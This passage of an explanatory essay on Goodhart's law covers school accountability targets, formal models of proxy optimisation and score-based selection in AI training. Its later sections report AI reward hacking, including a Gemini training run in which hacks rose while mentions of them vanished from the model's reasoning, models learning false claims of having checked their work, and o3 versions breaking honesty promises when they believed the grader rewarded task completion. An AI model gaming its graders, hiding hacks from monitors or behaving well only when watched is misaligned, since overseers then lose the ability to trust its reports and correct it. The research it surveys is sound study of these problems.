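In schools, the borderline cases are pupils, and researchers can follow their individual scores. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in the United States in 2002, schools were judged by the share of pupils who reached a set level of proficiency. A pupil just below that level could raise a school's share by gaining a few marks, while pupils far below or already well above it could gain many marks without changing the share.

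In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) used test scores from Chicago to see which pupils the schools helped. They compared pupils who took the fifth-grade tests just after the law came in with earlier pupils who had done equally well in third grade. Pupils in the middle of the range scored noticeably higher than their predecessors. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. An earlier reform by the city, in 1996, had a similar effect. Which pupils gained, and by how much, seemed to depend on how demanding the proficiency level was, which supports the idea that teachers had shifted their attention to pupils near it.

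Schools mainly shifted effort to borderline pupils. Pupils well above the line did not clearly gain, but there is no evidence that they generally fell towards it. The weakest pupils neither improved nor declined. Pupils in the middle gained on the same tests that schools were under pressure to do well on, so some of their gains may reflect test practice more than wider learning.

Chicago also had outright cheating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for classrooms where pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers and where scores leapt one year and fell back the next. Pupils who have really learned more should keep most of their gains when they move to another teacher, so a sharp fall suggests that someone altered their answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each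 year.

England had a similar threshold for many years. League tables ranked secondary schools by the share of pupils with at least five grades between A* and C at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. For a pupil with four such grades, turning one D into a C improved the school's result, but turning a C into an A or a G into an E did not. For *Rationing Education* (2000), Gillborn and Youdell studied two London schools that concentrated extra help on pupils at the border between C and D. They compared the practice to emergency triage.

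Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2005), in *Who Wins and Who Loses from School Accountability?*, looked for the same thing in the results of a whole national cohort. Schools had an incentive to neglect pupils at both ends of the ability range, but the loss they report was among pupils of very low ability, who made less progress and got worse exam results. So the English evidence also supports the view that schools moved effort to pupils near the border. It does not show able pupils' grades falling to Cs, and pupils who hope to go to a good university have their own reasons to want As.

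By 2018 the measure had few defenders among exam researchers. The foreword to Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2018) mentions it as an example of holding on too long to something "known to be problematic or defective". By then England had replaced it with a measure that gives schools credit for every grade a pupil gains.

Publishing results may still have helped pupils overall. Wales stopped publishing school league tables after it gained its own government, and researchers from Bristol found that this made its exam results at 16 worse than England's, according to LSE. If they are right, the English tables raised average results while leading schools to direct help away from the pupils furthest behind.

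## Why qualities left out of the score sink to their lower limit

Pressure for one result often takes time and money away from others, as it did from follow-up care at the English hospital with a target for new eye patients. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that these other results may fall as far as they can. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them, as it was for King Midas when everything he touched turned to gold.

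### A model with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this idea into a mathematical model. The state of the world consists of several features, and a person always prefers more of each, other things being equal. A machine acts on her behalf, but its score counts only some of the features. Raising any feature uses more of a limited stock of resources, so once the resources run out, the machine can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature also has a lower limit.

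Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is represented by a number, and the true goal is their sum. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score.

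In an invented example, revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. None of them can fall below 0. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four features at 5. But the machine can still raise the score, which includes only revenue and engagement and is now 10. It ends with those two at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the true value also rises and then falls, whichever two features are included in the score.

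Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a state with the highest possible score, every feature the score leaves out is at its lower limit. Suppose diversity were still above its limit. The machine could reduce it slightly without changing the score, then spend the freed resources on revenue, which would raise the score. So the original score could not have been the highest possible. The same argument applies to any other feature the score leaves out.

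The machine in this proof cuts diversity even if it is not hostile to it, because cutting diversity frees resources and keeping it brings the machine no benefit. The manager in the earlier model of effort, by contrast, sometimes stayed above a threshold because she took pride in her service.

The proof does require that the machine can trade one feature for another. The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with a nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes. Adding nail-making machines increases the number without changing the nails' size or strength, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to have. But it is a bad guide to which mould to use, because a smaller mould also increases the number while making each nail smaller.

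The theorem also assumes that a higher value of a counted feature is always better. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, asks what happens if an AI system only has to produce an ordinary number of widgets, say 15. It might then seem to have no reason to disturb anything else. But suppose output *v* varies by chance and the score is −(*v* − 15)². The expected score is

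−var(*v*) − (E(*v*) − 15)²

The system can make the second term zero by doing its job normally. It can still improve the first term by making output unnaturally steady, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. An ordinary target may therefore give the system a reason to push something else to an extreme.

### Two features and one score

Neth uses a smaller example, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. There are two features, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. The true value is *x* + *y*, but beauty is hard to measure, so the score is *x* alone. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to states where

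2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so putting everything into one feature is wasteful. The best state divides the resources equally between the features. Each feature is then log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and the true value is about 6.64.

A machine that maximises *x* reduces *y* to 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 for *x*, which reaches log₂ 19, or about 4.25. The true value is also about 4.25, because beauty adds nothing to it.

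On the way to this state, the score and the true value can rise together until the resources run out. Suppose both features start at 2, which uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources. The machine can raise *x* to 4 without changing *y*, and each unit this adds to the score also adds a unit of true value, which rises from 4 to 6. The resources are then used up. The machine can gain another 0.25 of score only by giving up both remaining units of *y*, which lowers the true value to 4.25.

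Before the resources ran out, the score would have looked perfect. Once they ran out, the relationship between score and true value reversed, although *x* measured happiness as accurately as ever. This is measure failure, and it happened because *y* fell to its lower limit. Here, one of the two ideas that share Goodhart's name causes the other, whereas they are easy to separate in the parcel firm's case.

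A state is **Pareto-optimal** if nobody can improve one feature without making another worse. According to *Constructing Goodhart*, the harm starts only once a system has reached such a state, and most real systems are probably near one already. If a factory can improve something without a drawback, everyone usually agrees to do it, so the remaining arguments between departments are about trade-offs. Pushing for more nails then has to make something else worse, though it may still be worthwhile at first if the factory has focused too much on quality and makes too few.

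### Adding a required minimum

Suppose the person adds a rule that *y* must be at least 2. The lower limit is now a rule instead of a fact about the world, but the proof works the same way. The machine could trade any *y* above 2 for more *x*, so it sets *y* to exactly 2. That leaves 16 for *x*, so *x* is 4 and the true value is 6.

| Required minimum for *y* | *y* the machine chooses | Score (*x*) | True value (*x* + *y*) |
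|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

In every row, *y* is exactly at the minimum, so the minimum is a **binding constraint**. Under the usual definition, a constraint is binding if its two sides are equal at the best solution (see, for example, the course notes *Lesson 52*, 2025). Here the machine would also get a higher score if the rule were relaxed. If the score were *x* + *y*, the machine would choose 3.32 for each feature with or without the rule that *y* must be at least 2, so that rule would be non-binding.

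Suppose both features start at 3, and the score and the minimum of 2 take effect together. Then *y* falls to exactly 2, as the popular complaint about standards predicts, but it would have fallen to 0 without the minimum. As in the model of effort, the minimum limits a decline that it might seem to have caused.

A binding minimum always lowers the score, so it looks like a pure loss to anyone who watches only the score. The score lost per unit increase in the minimum is the constraint's **shadow price**. Raising the minimum from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score by about 0.03 but raises *y* by 0.1, for a net gain of about 0.07 in true value. Raising it from 3 to 3.1 lowers the score by about 0.07, so the net gain is only 0.03. Raising it from 4 to 4.1 lowers the score by nearly 0.5, which outweighs the gain in *y*. The best minimum is 3.32, where the value of a little more *y* equals the value of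 the *x* lost. Finding it requires knowing how much *y* is worth compared with *x*. However, any minimum between 2 and 4 gives a true value of at least 6, so a rough guess would do fairly well.

### When somebody can fake the minimum

So far we have assumed that the person can observe *y* well enough to enforce the rule. Suppose instead that inspectors check a reading of *y*, and that the machine can push the reading one unit above the truth without using any resources. A required reading of 2 then keeps *y* at only 1. This leaves 18 for *x*, which rises to 4.17, so the true value is 5.17 instead of 6. The inspectors see a reading of 2 and a score of 4.17, so the total appears to have risen from 6 to 6.17.

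Goodhart's law applies here in both senses. The reading no longer shows the true level of *y*, and *y* itself has dropped to the lowest level that passes inspection. The minimum still helps, since 5.17 is better than 4.25. It would not help if the machine could inflate the reading without limit, because *y* would then fall to 0.

The machine gains 0.17 of score by faking a required reading of 2 and 0.42 by faking a required reading of 3, so a stricter minimum gives it a stronger reason to cheat. If cheating carried a penalty worth 0.3 of score, the machine would still gain by cheating when the requirement was 3, but not when it was 2.

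If every reading is one unit too high, and the inspectors know this, they can require a reading one unit higher. The problem is harder if only some machines are rigged. A required reading of 4 would keep the rigged machines at a true 3, with a value of 6.58, but it would push the accurate machines up to a true 4, with a value of only 6.

### When does maximising the score do harm?

The first theorem doesn't show that maximising the score is harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, under which harm is certain. For any level of true value, the states that are achievable with the available resources and worth at least that much, ignoring the lower limits, must form a compact set. This roughly means that nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without running out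 of resources or dropping below the chosen level.

Maximising any score that leaves out a feature will eventually push the true value below whatever level we name, as long as the feature's lower limit is low enough. In the two-feature example, if *y* could fall to −100, the machine would take it there, even though this would raise the score only from 4.25 to 4.32. The true value would then be about −95.7.

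One of Neth's two objections to using this theorem as a general explanation is that the lower limit may not be low enough. If both features start at 2 and *y* cannot go below 0, the true value ends at 4.25, slightly higher than the 4 it started at. Compactness holds, but the machine has done no harm overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the condition about lower limits openly, so this doesn't refute their theorem. But it means we can't tell from the theorem whether a real system, with its actual limits, will do harm.

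His other objection is that Compactness excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace the true value *x* + *y* with

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*))

This is always between 0 and 1, and it ranks states in the same order as before. The best state is still the one with 3.32 of each feature, and the machine still goes to the corner. But every state is now worth more than 0, so somebody could reduce *y* forever without the value dropping below 0, and Compactness fails. The machine makes the same choices in both versions and people would rank the results the same way, so a good explanation of the harm shouldn't depend on which version we use.

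Neth proposes two other conditions:

1. **Minimal Balance**: in any state with the highest possible true value, at least one uncounted feature is above its lower limit.
2. **Actual Balance**: some uncounted feature is above its lower limit now, and every possible state with that feature at its limit is worse than the present one.

Maximising the score drives every uncounted feature to its limit, so it cannot lead to the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it leads to a state worse than the present one if Actual Balance holds. In the two-feature example, Minimal Balance holds wherever we start. Actual Balance fails if both features start at 2 but holds if both start at 3, because the true value is then 6 and no state with *y* at 0 is worth more than 4.25.

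Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. The theorem shows that the uncounted feature goes to its limit, and under Actual Balance any such state is worse than the present. But the condition is still useful because we can check whether it holds in a particular case. Neth considers a university department that maximises its number of publications. Perhaps a little less significance per paper is acceptable in exchange for many more papers. But if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make the department better than it is now. The same seems true of the eye hospital, where no number of new appointments would make up for having no follow-up care.

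He also suggests calculating the **ideal proxy loss**, which is the best possible true value minus the true value we get by maximising the score. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, so a full measurement of both features would be worth paying for if it cost less than that. With a reliable minimum of 2 for *y*, the loss is only 0.64, so a full measurement would have to cost less than 0.64 to be worthwhile. The inspectors need to know only whether *y* has reached 2, which may be easier than measuring it exactly.

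All these results describe where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there, so a score that people stop using early may have only good effects.

### When neglect is right, or avoidable

Sometimes a feature left out of the score ought to sink. In another of Neth's examples, *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the score is *y*. The machine reduces *x* to its lower limit of 0 and raises *y* to 5, for a true value of 10. This is bad for someone who cares only about *x*, but it is the best possible outcome for the person the machine works for, because each unit of resources does twice as much good when it goes to *y*.

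The machine may also avoid doing harm if it leaves the uncounted features as it found them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if it holds them constant, and the score reflects the true value with those features fixed, every gain in score is an equal gain in true value. In the two-feature example, a machine that starts with 3 of each and keeps *y* at 3 can raise *x* to 3.58, for a true value of 6.58. Requiring *y* to be at least 3 has the same effect. Leaving uncounted features unchanged is difficult because a machine would have to avoid affecting many things, some of which nobody has listed.

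The designers could also keep changing the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that it count two features at each stage, the one on which extra resources do the most good and the one on which they do the least, while the machine holds the others fixed. On the website that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the designers could first count revenue and diversity, which would both move to 5. Counting engagement quality and well-being next would move those to 5 as well, bringing the total to its maximum of 20.

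However, the second round uses well-being, the feature that was hard to measure. Neth objects that if people could measure every feature and knew how much each was worth, it is unclear why they would need a proxy. He also considers stopping when things start to get worse. This needs less information, but the harm may show up late or have another cause.

### A score that counts everything

A score can go wrong even if it counts every feature people care about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied scores that include all these features but make different trade-offs between them than people do. Maximising such a score always leads to a Pareto-optimal state, but for some scores this is the Pareto-optimal state that people like least. In their example, an AI system running a restaurant counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction,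 but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove only that such scores exist, and say they can't tell how likely training is to produce one.

In the two-feature example, suppose the score is *x* + *wy*, where *w* is the weight on *y*. If *w* is a half, the machine chooses about 3.74 for *x* and 2.74 for *y*, for a true value of 6.47. If *w* is a tenth, *y* falls to 0.86 and the true value to 5.05. If *w* is less than one nineteenth, *y* falls to 0, just as it would if *y* were left out of the score.

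Requiring *y* to be at least 2 would raise the true value to 6 in the last two cases and leave the first unchanged. The minimum only has an effect when the weight on *y* is below a quarter, and it then holds *y* at exactly 2. At higher weights, *y* is already above 2.

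## What happens when the highest-scoring AI behaviour is selected

The imaginary machine in these examples always finds the highest score its resources allow, but developers can't do that with a real AI system. They let the system produce many outputs, score them and favour the ones that did well. The result therefore depends on which outputs the system happens to produce and what errors the scores contain.

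### Sampling, scoring and keeping

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write good summaries of news articles. The model's output is partly random, so the same request produces a different summary each time. The developer has the model write 100 summaries of one article, scores them all, and shows the reader only the highest-scoring one. This is **best-of-*n* sampling**, here with *n* = 100. She could instead keep every summary that scores above a cut-off, which might leave two or three. Neither method changes the model. To make the improvement last, she can train the model on the summaries she kept, so that it writes similar ones more often, and then repeat the process.

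**Reinforcement learning** applies the same idea more gradually. After each batch of outputs, training makes those with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, by an amount that depends on the score. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so after thousands of rounds the model may write things the original almost never would have, whereas best-of-*n* sampling can only pick from what the original writes.

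Summaries have no answer key, and people can't read millions of them. Developers therefore show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a second model, a **reward model**, to give the preferred output the higher score. (For programming tasks, automatic tests can score the output, often as pass or fail.) A reward model is a proxy for human judgement and makes mistakes, so it might, for example, score a summary too highly because the summary sounds confident.

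### A score that is half error

Let *Q* be a summary's true quality and *E* the error in its score *S*, so that

*S* = *Q* + *E*

Suppose *Q* and *E* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A cut-off of 2.83 is two standard deviations above the mean, and 2.3 per cent of summaries exceed it. If φ is the standard normal density and Φ the distribution function, the average score of these summaries is

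√2 × φ(2) / (1 − Φ(2)) ≈ 1.414 × 0.05399 / 0.02275 ≈ 3.36

Quality and error vary equally, so among the summaries that pass, each averages 1.68, half the average score. A developer who took the scores at face value would expect summaries twice as good as the ones she got. Selection still helped her considerably, raising average quality from 0 to 1.68, but if she could have kept the top 2.3 per cent by quality itself, the average would have been 2.37.

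Best-of-*n* sampling gives similar results. The last column of this table shows what the developer could achieve if she could see quality directly.

| Summaries sampled | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Average quality if she picked by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
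| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Each row costs ten times as much as the one above it and adds less, but quality never falls.

The score becomes much less useful for telling good summaries from bad. Its correlation with quality falls from 0.71 across all summaries to 0.32 among those above the cut-off. This fits Strathern's sentence quite well, although nobody has tampered with anything. The remaining summaries have similar scores, so small differences between them are a poor guide to which is better, much as a 2.1 is a poor guide to applicants once nearly all of them have one.

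Half of the summaries above the cut-off are within 0.4 of it because higher scores are rarer. A chart of only the summaries the developer kept looks rather like the hospital trusts that crowded at 92 per cent, and could be misread as a sign that quality had sunk to the minimum. Out of all 10,000 summaries, about 200 score within 0.4 below the cut-off and about 115 within 0.4 above it, so the numbers tail off smoothly on both sides. A threshold effect would leave a spike just above the line, because somebody had moved results there. Here a summary that scored 5 before the developer chose her cut-off still scores 5, and she keeps it, whereas the parcel firm's North depot really did slow down.

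Suppose the score doesn't measure some quality that also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If that quality is unrelated to the score, its average among the summaries that pass is still 0. If its correlation with the score is −0.5, perhaps because the quality is brevity and the reward model gives long summaries higher scores, its average drops to about −1.19. The theorem that uncounted features sink to their lower limit requires a trade-off of this kind.

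### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant also define selection by a cut-off and distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal. The summaries are an example of **regressional Goodhart**, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. This happens to some degree with every inexact measure.

In **extremal Goodhart**, selection leads to conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its highest readings no longer match the damage the wind causes. A reward model can fail in the same way on outputs unlike any in the human comparisons used to train it.

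**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention. For instance, a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them doesn't improve what the marks were supposed to reflect. In **adversarial Goodhart**, somebody with different goals responds to the fact that the measure matters, like the drivers who scanned parcels early, or the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

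Regressional and extremal Goodhart can occur without anyone reacting to the measure. The definition contains a cut-off *c*, but the person in charge uses it to choose between states rather than to reward somebody who might ease off after reaching it.

### When more selection is useless or harmful

Quality kept rising in the summaries example because extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the distribution's **tail**, meaning how quickly values become rarer as they get larger. They keep the top fraction *α* of outputs by score and study how score and quality correlate within that group as *α* shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation gets close to zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further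 selection does harm.

When errors in the score are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality approaches zero, but extremely slowly. Exponential errors have a slightly thicker tail. With these errors, if quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, raising the cut-off score beyond a certain point removes good and bad outputs in the same proportions. The average score keeps rising, but the average quality stays the same.

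If the errors follow a **power law**, very large errors are much more common. Let their density be proportional to 1/*x*⁴, and set the cut-off at 100. An output of quality 1 needs an error of at least 99 to pass, and an output of quality 0 needs at least 100. Errors above 99 are only about 3 per cent more common than errors above 100, so quality makes almost no difference to which outputs pass. The average quality of the outputs that pass is close to 0.5, the average without any selection. A more moderate cut-off would give a higher average.

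Among the selected outputs, the worse ones can have higher average scores. With this power law, errors above *x* exceed it by *x*/2 on average. If the cut-off score is 10, outputs of quality 0 need an error of at least 10 to be selected, and those selected score 15 on average. Outputs of quality 1 need an error of at least 9, and those selected score 14.5 on average.

Even mild selection can cause this kind of harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors are thick-tailed and a score has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, keeping less than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the figure is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the summaries example, however, the correlation is only 0.71, yet selecting the top 2.3 per cent is well worthwhile. If quality has a thicker tail than error, a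 very high score usually means exceptional quality, so the measure becomes more reliable at the top.

They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it has already shown them. The measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the measure's correlation with the user's true satisfaction is 0.8, which most people would consider good. The best version has a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, has a true satisfaction of 986. The model is much too simple to support conclusions about any real platform, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with true satisfaction overall and still be badly wrong at the very top of the range.

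So far the errors have been independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If quality and error are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, and *a* is greater than *b*, the average quality of outputs above a high cut-off *m* is approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and no covariance, quality makes up two thirds of a very high score. If *c* is 0.5, meaning that better outputs also tend to get more generous errors, quality's share drops to 62.5 per cent. If *c* is −0.5, it rises to 75 per cent. In each case the correlation between score and quality within the selected group goes to zero while quality keeps rising, which they call benign. That seems the right word for the summaries too, although their equal variances fall just outside the condition.

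In the other case, the errors have a heavy tail, and larger errors tend to go with lower quality. Selection then drives quality to its minimum. Oddly, a somewhat lighter tail makes quality fall faster. To judge whether a score is safe to select on, people therefore need to know what its large errors have in common as well as how many there are.

### Keeping a model close to where it started

Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance by the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, which is small if the trained model gives outputs nearly the same probabilities as the original did. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors in the score have a light tail, the right strength of penalty allows quality to rise without limit. If the tail is heavy, some models get an arbitrarily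 high average score while being no more useful than the original.

Suppose a faulty reward model gives a score of 1,000,000 to a string of nonsense that the original model writes once in a million attempts. Every other output scores 0 on average, so the average score is 1. If training raises the chance of the nonsense to one in a thousand, the average score rises to 1,000, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006, because 999 outputs in a thousand are the same as before. A penalty on KL divergence would have to be enormous to outweigh this gain. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed, a score of 1,000,000 would never turn up in practice.

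The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. That is reassuring about those models, but heavy tails are common elsewhere, and later sources of reward might have them.

### How far reward models can be pushed

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used language models of the GPT-3 generation. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models to predict which outputs the large one would score higher, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. True quality usually rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising, an effect they call **overoptimisation**.

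For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of this, true quality was close to

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* reflects the early gain and *β* how quickly things go wrong. (This *α* has nothing to do with the fraction selected above.) The best value of *d* is *α*/2*β*. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, for example, quality would peak at *d* = 2.5, or a best-of-1,400 sample, with a value of 1.25. By a best-of-60,000 sample it would be down to about 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with ln *d* in place of the second *d*.

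Larger reward models trained on more comparisons were less prone to overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Surprisingly, making the language model bigger did not make overoptimisation worse. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

True quality fell, which wouldn't have happened if scores were just quality plus independent normal error. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal Goodhart. Longer answers may usually be better in the comparisons used to train a reward model, so it learns to reward length. Selection then pushes the language model towards answers far longer than any in those comparisons, where extra length no longer helps. This error depends on the kind of output, so even a reward model whose errors have light tails isn't necessarily safe to optimise against.

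They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could do so.

By 2026, researchers worried less about overlong answers than about **reward hacking**, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the tests for its code. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' own documentation reports such behaviour in recent leading models. There may have been progress since, as *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a drop in cheating is good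 news only if the methods for detecting it still work, and a training run at Google shows how they can stop working.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and the resulting model did not become part of any product.

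During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who relied on the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter.

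The number of hacks the model openly discussed may have fallen by much less than 61 per cent. If it hacked 100 times in some period at the start and, judging by the features of its solutions, 126 times in a similar period at the end, it would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126, a drop of only 10 per cent. If these figures are roughly right, most of the 61 per cent fall came from the model using fewer telltale words when it mentioned a hack.

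This is closer to what Goodhart saw in the 1970s than most examples of Goodhart's law are. The number of hacking words per sign of hacking fell to about 31 per cent of its original level, much as the ratio of money to income fell when the corset pushed business out of bank deposits. The drop was in the visible evidence of hacking, which did not fall to any required level.

Goodhart's wording refers to pressure "for control purposes", but nobody at Google was trying to control the reasoning in this run. The relationship broke down anyway, so the pressure seems to matter more than its purpose.

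In a comparable Google run without the fault, the scoring process could not see the reasoning, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the words disappear, but weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which might have increased even without the penalty because successful hacks earn high scores either way. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

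Penalising the hacks themselves can have a similar effect. If an automatic monitor catches 80 hacks out of 100 and the developer penalises those, training still reinforces the 20 it missed, and the model may learn to hack only in those ways. Hu and colleagues instead propose letting the model learn from the 80 detected hacks, but confining what it learns to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect, perhaps because detected and undetected hacks rely on much the same skills.

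### Does the AI have to want the score?

The bankers and parcel drivers knew what the rules rewarded, but selection might produce similar behaviour in an AI system without such knowledge. If 100 of the 1,000 summaries end with a false claim that the model has checked every figure, and the claim adds 2 to the score without improving quality, about 28 of those 100 pass the cut-off of 2.83, along with about 20 of the other 900. Selection has then raised the share of summaries with the false claim from 10 per cent to 58 per cent. If the developer trains the model to write summaries with and without the claim in the new proportions and selects again, the share rises to 94 per cent.

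Among the summaries that pass the first round, those with the false claim have an average quality of 0.85, compared with 1.68 for the others. So the score has become a worse guide to quality. The model has also learned to include the false claim, because training reinforced whatever came with a high score, even though nothing in the process wanted one.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can earn high rewards in this way without any concept of reward, but ask whether some models are **reward-seeking**, meaning that they form beliefs about what their grader rewards and act on them. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developers intended.

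They solved this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader cares about completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership cares about honesty, and another on documents describing the opposite. They then gave both copies a programming task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They did not just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

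The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The late version also broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time without any of the documents used to instil these beliefs, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest.

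Across 14 programming tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on trivial coding style over those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which one the model favoured changed much less during training. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

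These results may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce them with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too light or too different to produce reward-seeking. Still, the result suggests that selection by score does not always create a model that thinks about its score.

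For some models, the evidence suggests that gaming is more than a crude habit of the kind the false claims illustrate. *Why do models task game*, a study of several recent systems, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader is, and whether it will get points for partial success. A crude habit would not respond to such beliefs.

Selection by score may also explain less than people tend to assume. Google DeepMind researchers report in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that most of the safety-relevant behaviour they measured in Gemini seems to come from its initial training on text and from **supervised fine-tuning**, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from reinforcement learning. This surprised them. Selection could still play a part, because developers can choose the example answers by score.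 To settle such questions, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common.

It seems clear that a measure can fail under selection whether or not the AI wants a high score, and that at least some models do take their grader into account. Whether a model does this matters most when developers test it. A model that makes false claims out of habit will probably make them in a test too, where developers can find them. But a model that behaves well only when it believes a grader rewards good behaviour may pass every test it recognises, and its results are then a poor guide to how it behaves when nobody is grading.

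## When AI training uses pass marks and limits

In the earlier model of effort, a manager's good performance fell to the required level only if she got no credit for exceeding it, was rewarded for using the saved effort elsewhere, and could control her results well enough to stay close to that level. AI training often has no manager, only a process that makes high-scoring behaviour more common. We can still use the same three conditions to tell whether this process will reduce a quality to its required minimum.

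Developers use scores in at least four ways, and the conditions give a different answer for each:

| Use of the score | Credit above the level? | Rewarded use for the surplus? | Enough control to land near the line? | Does behaviour fall to the minimum? |
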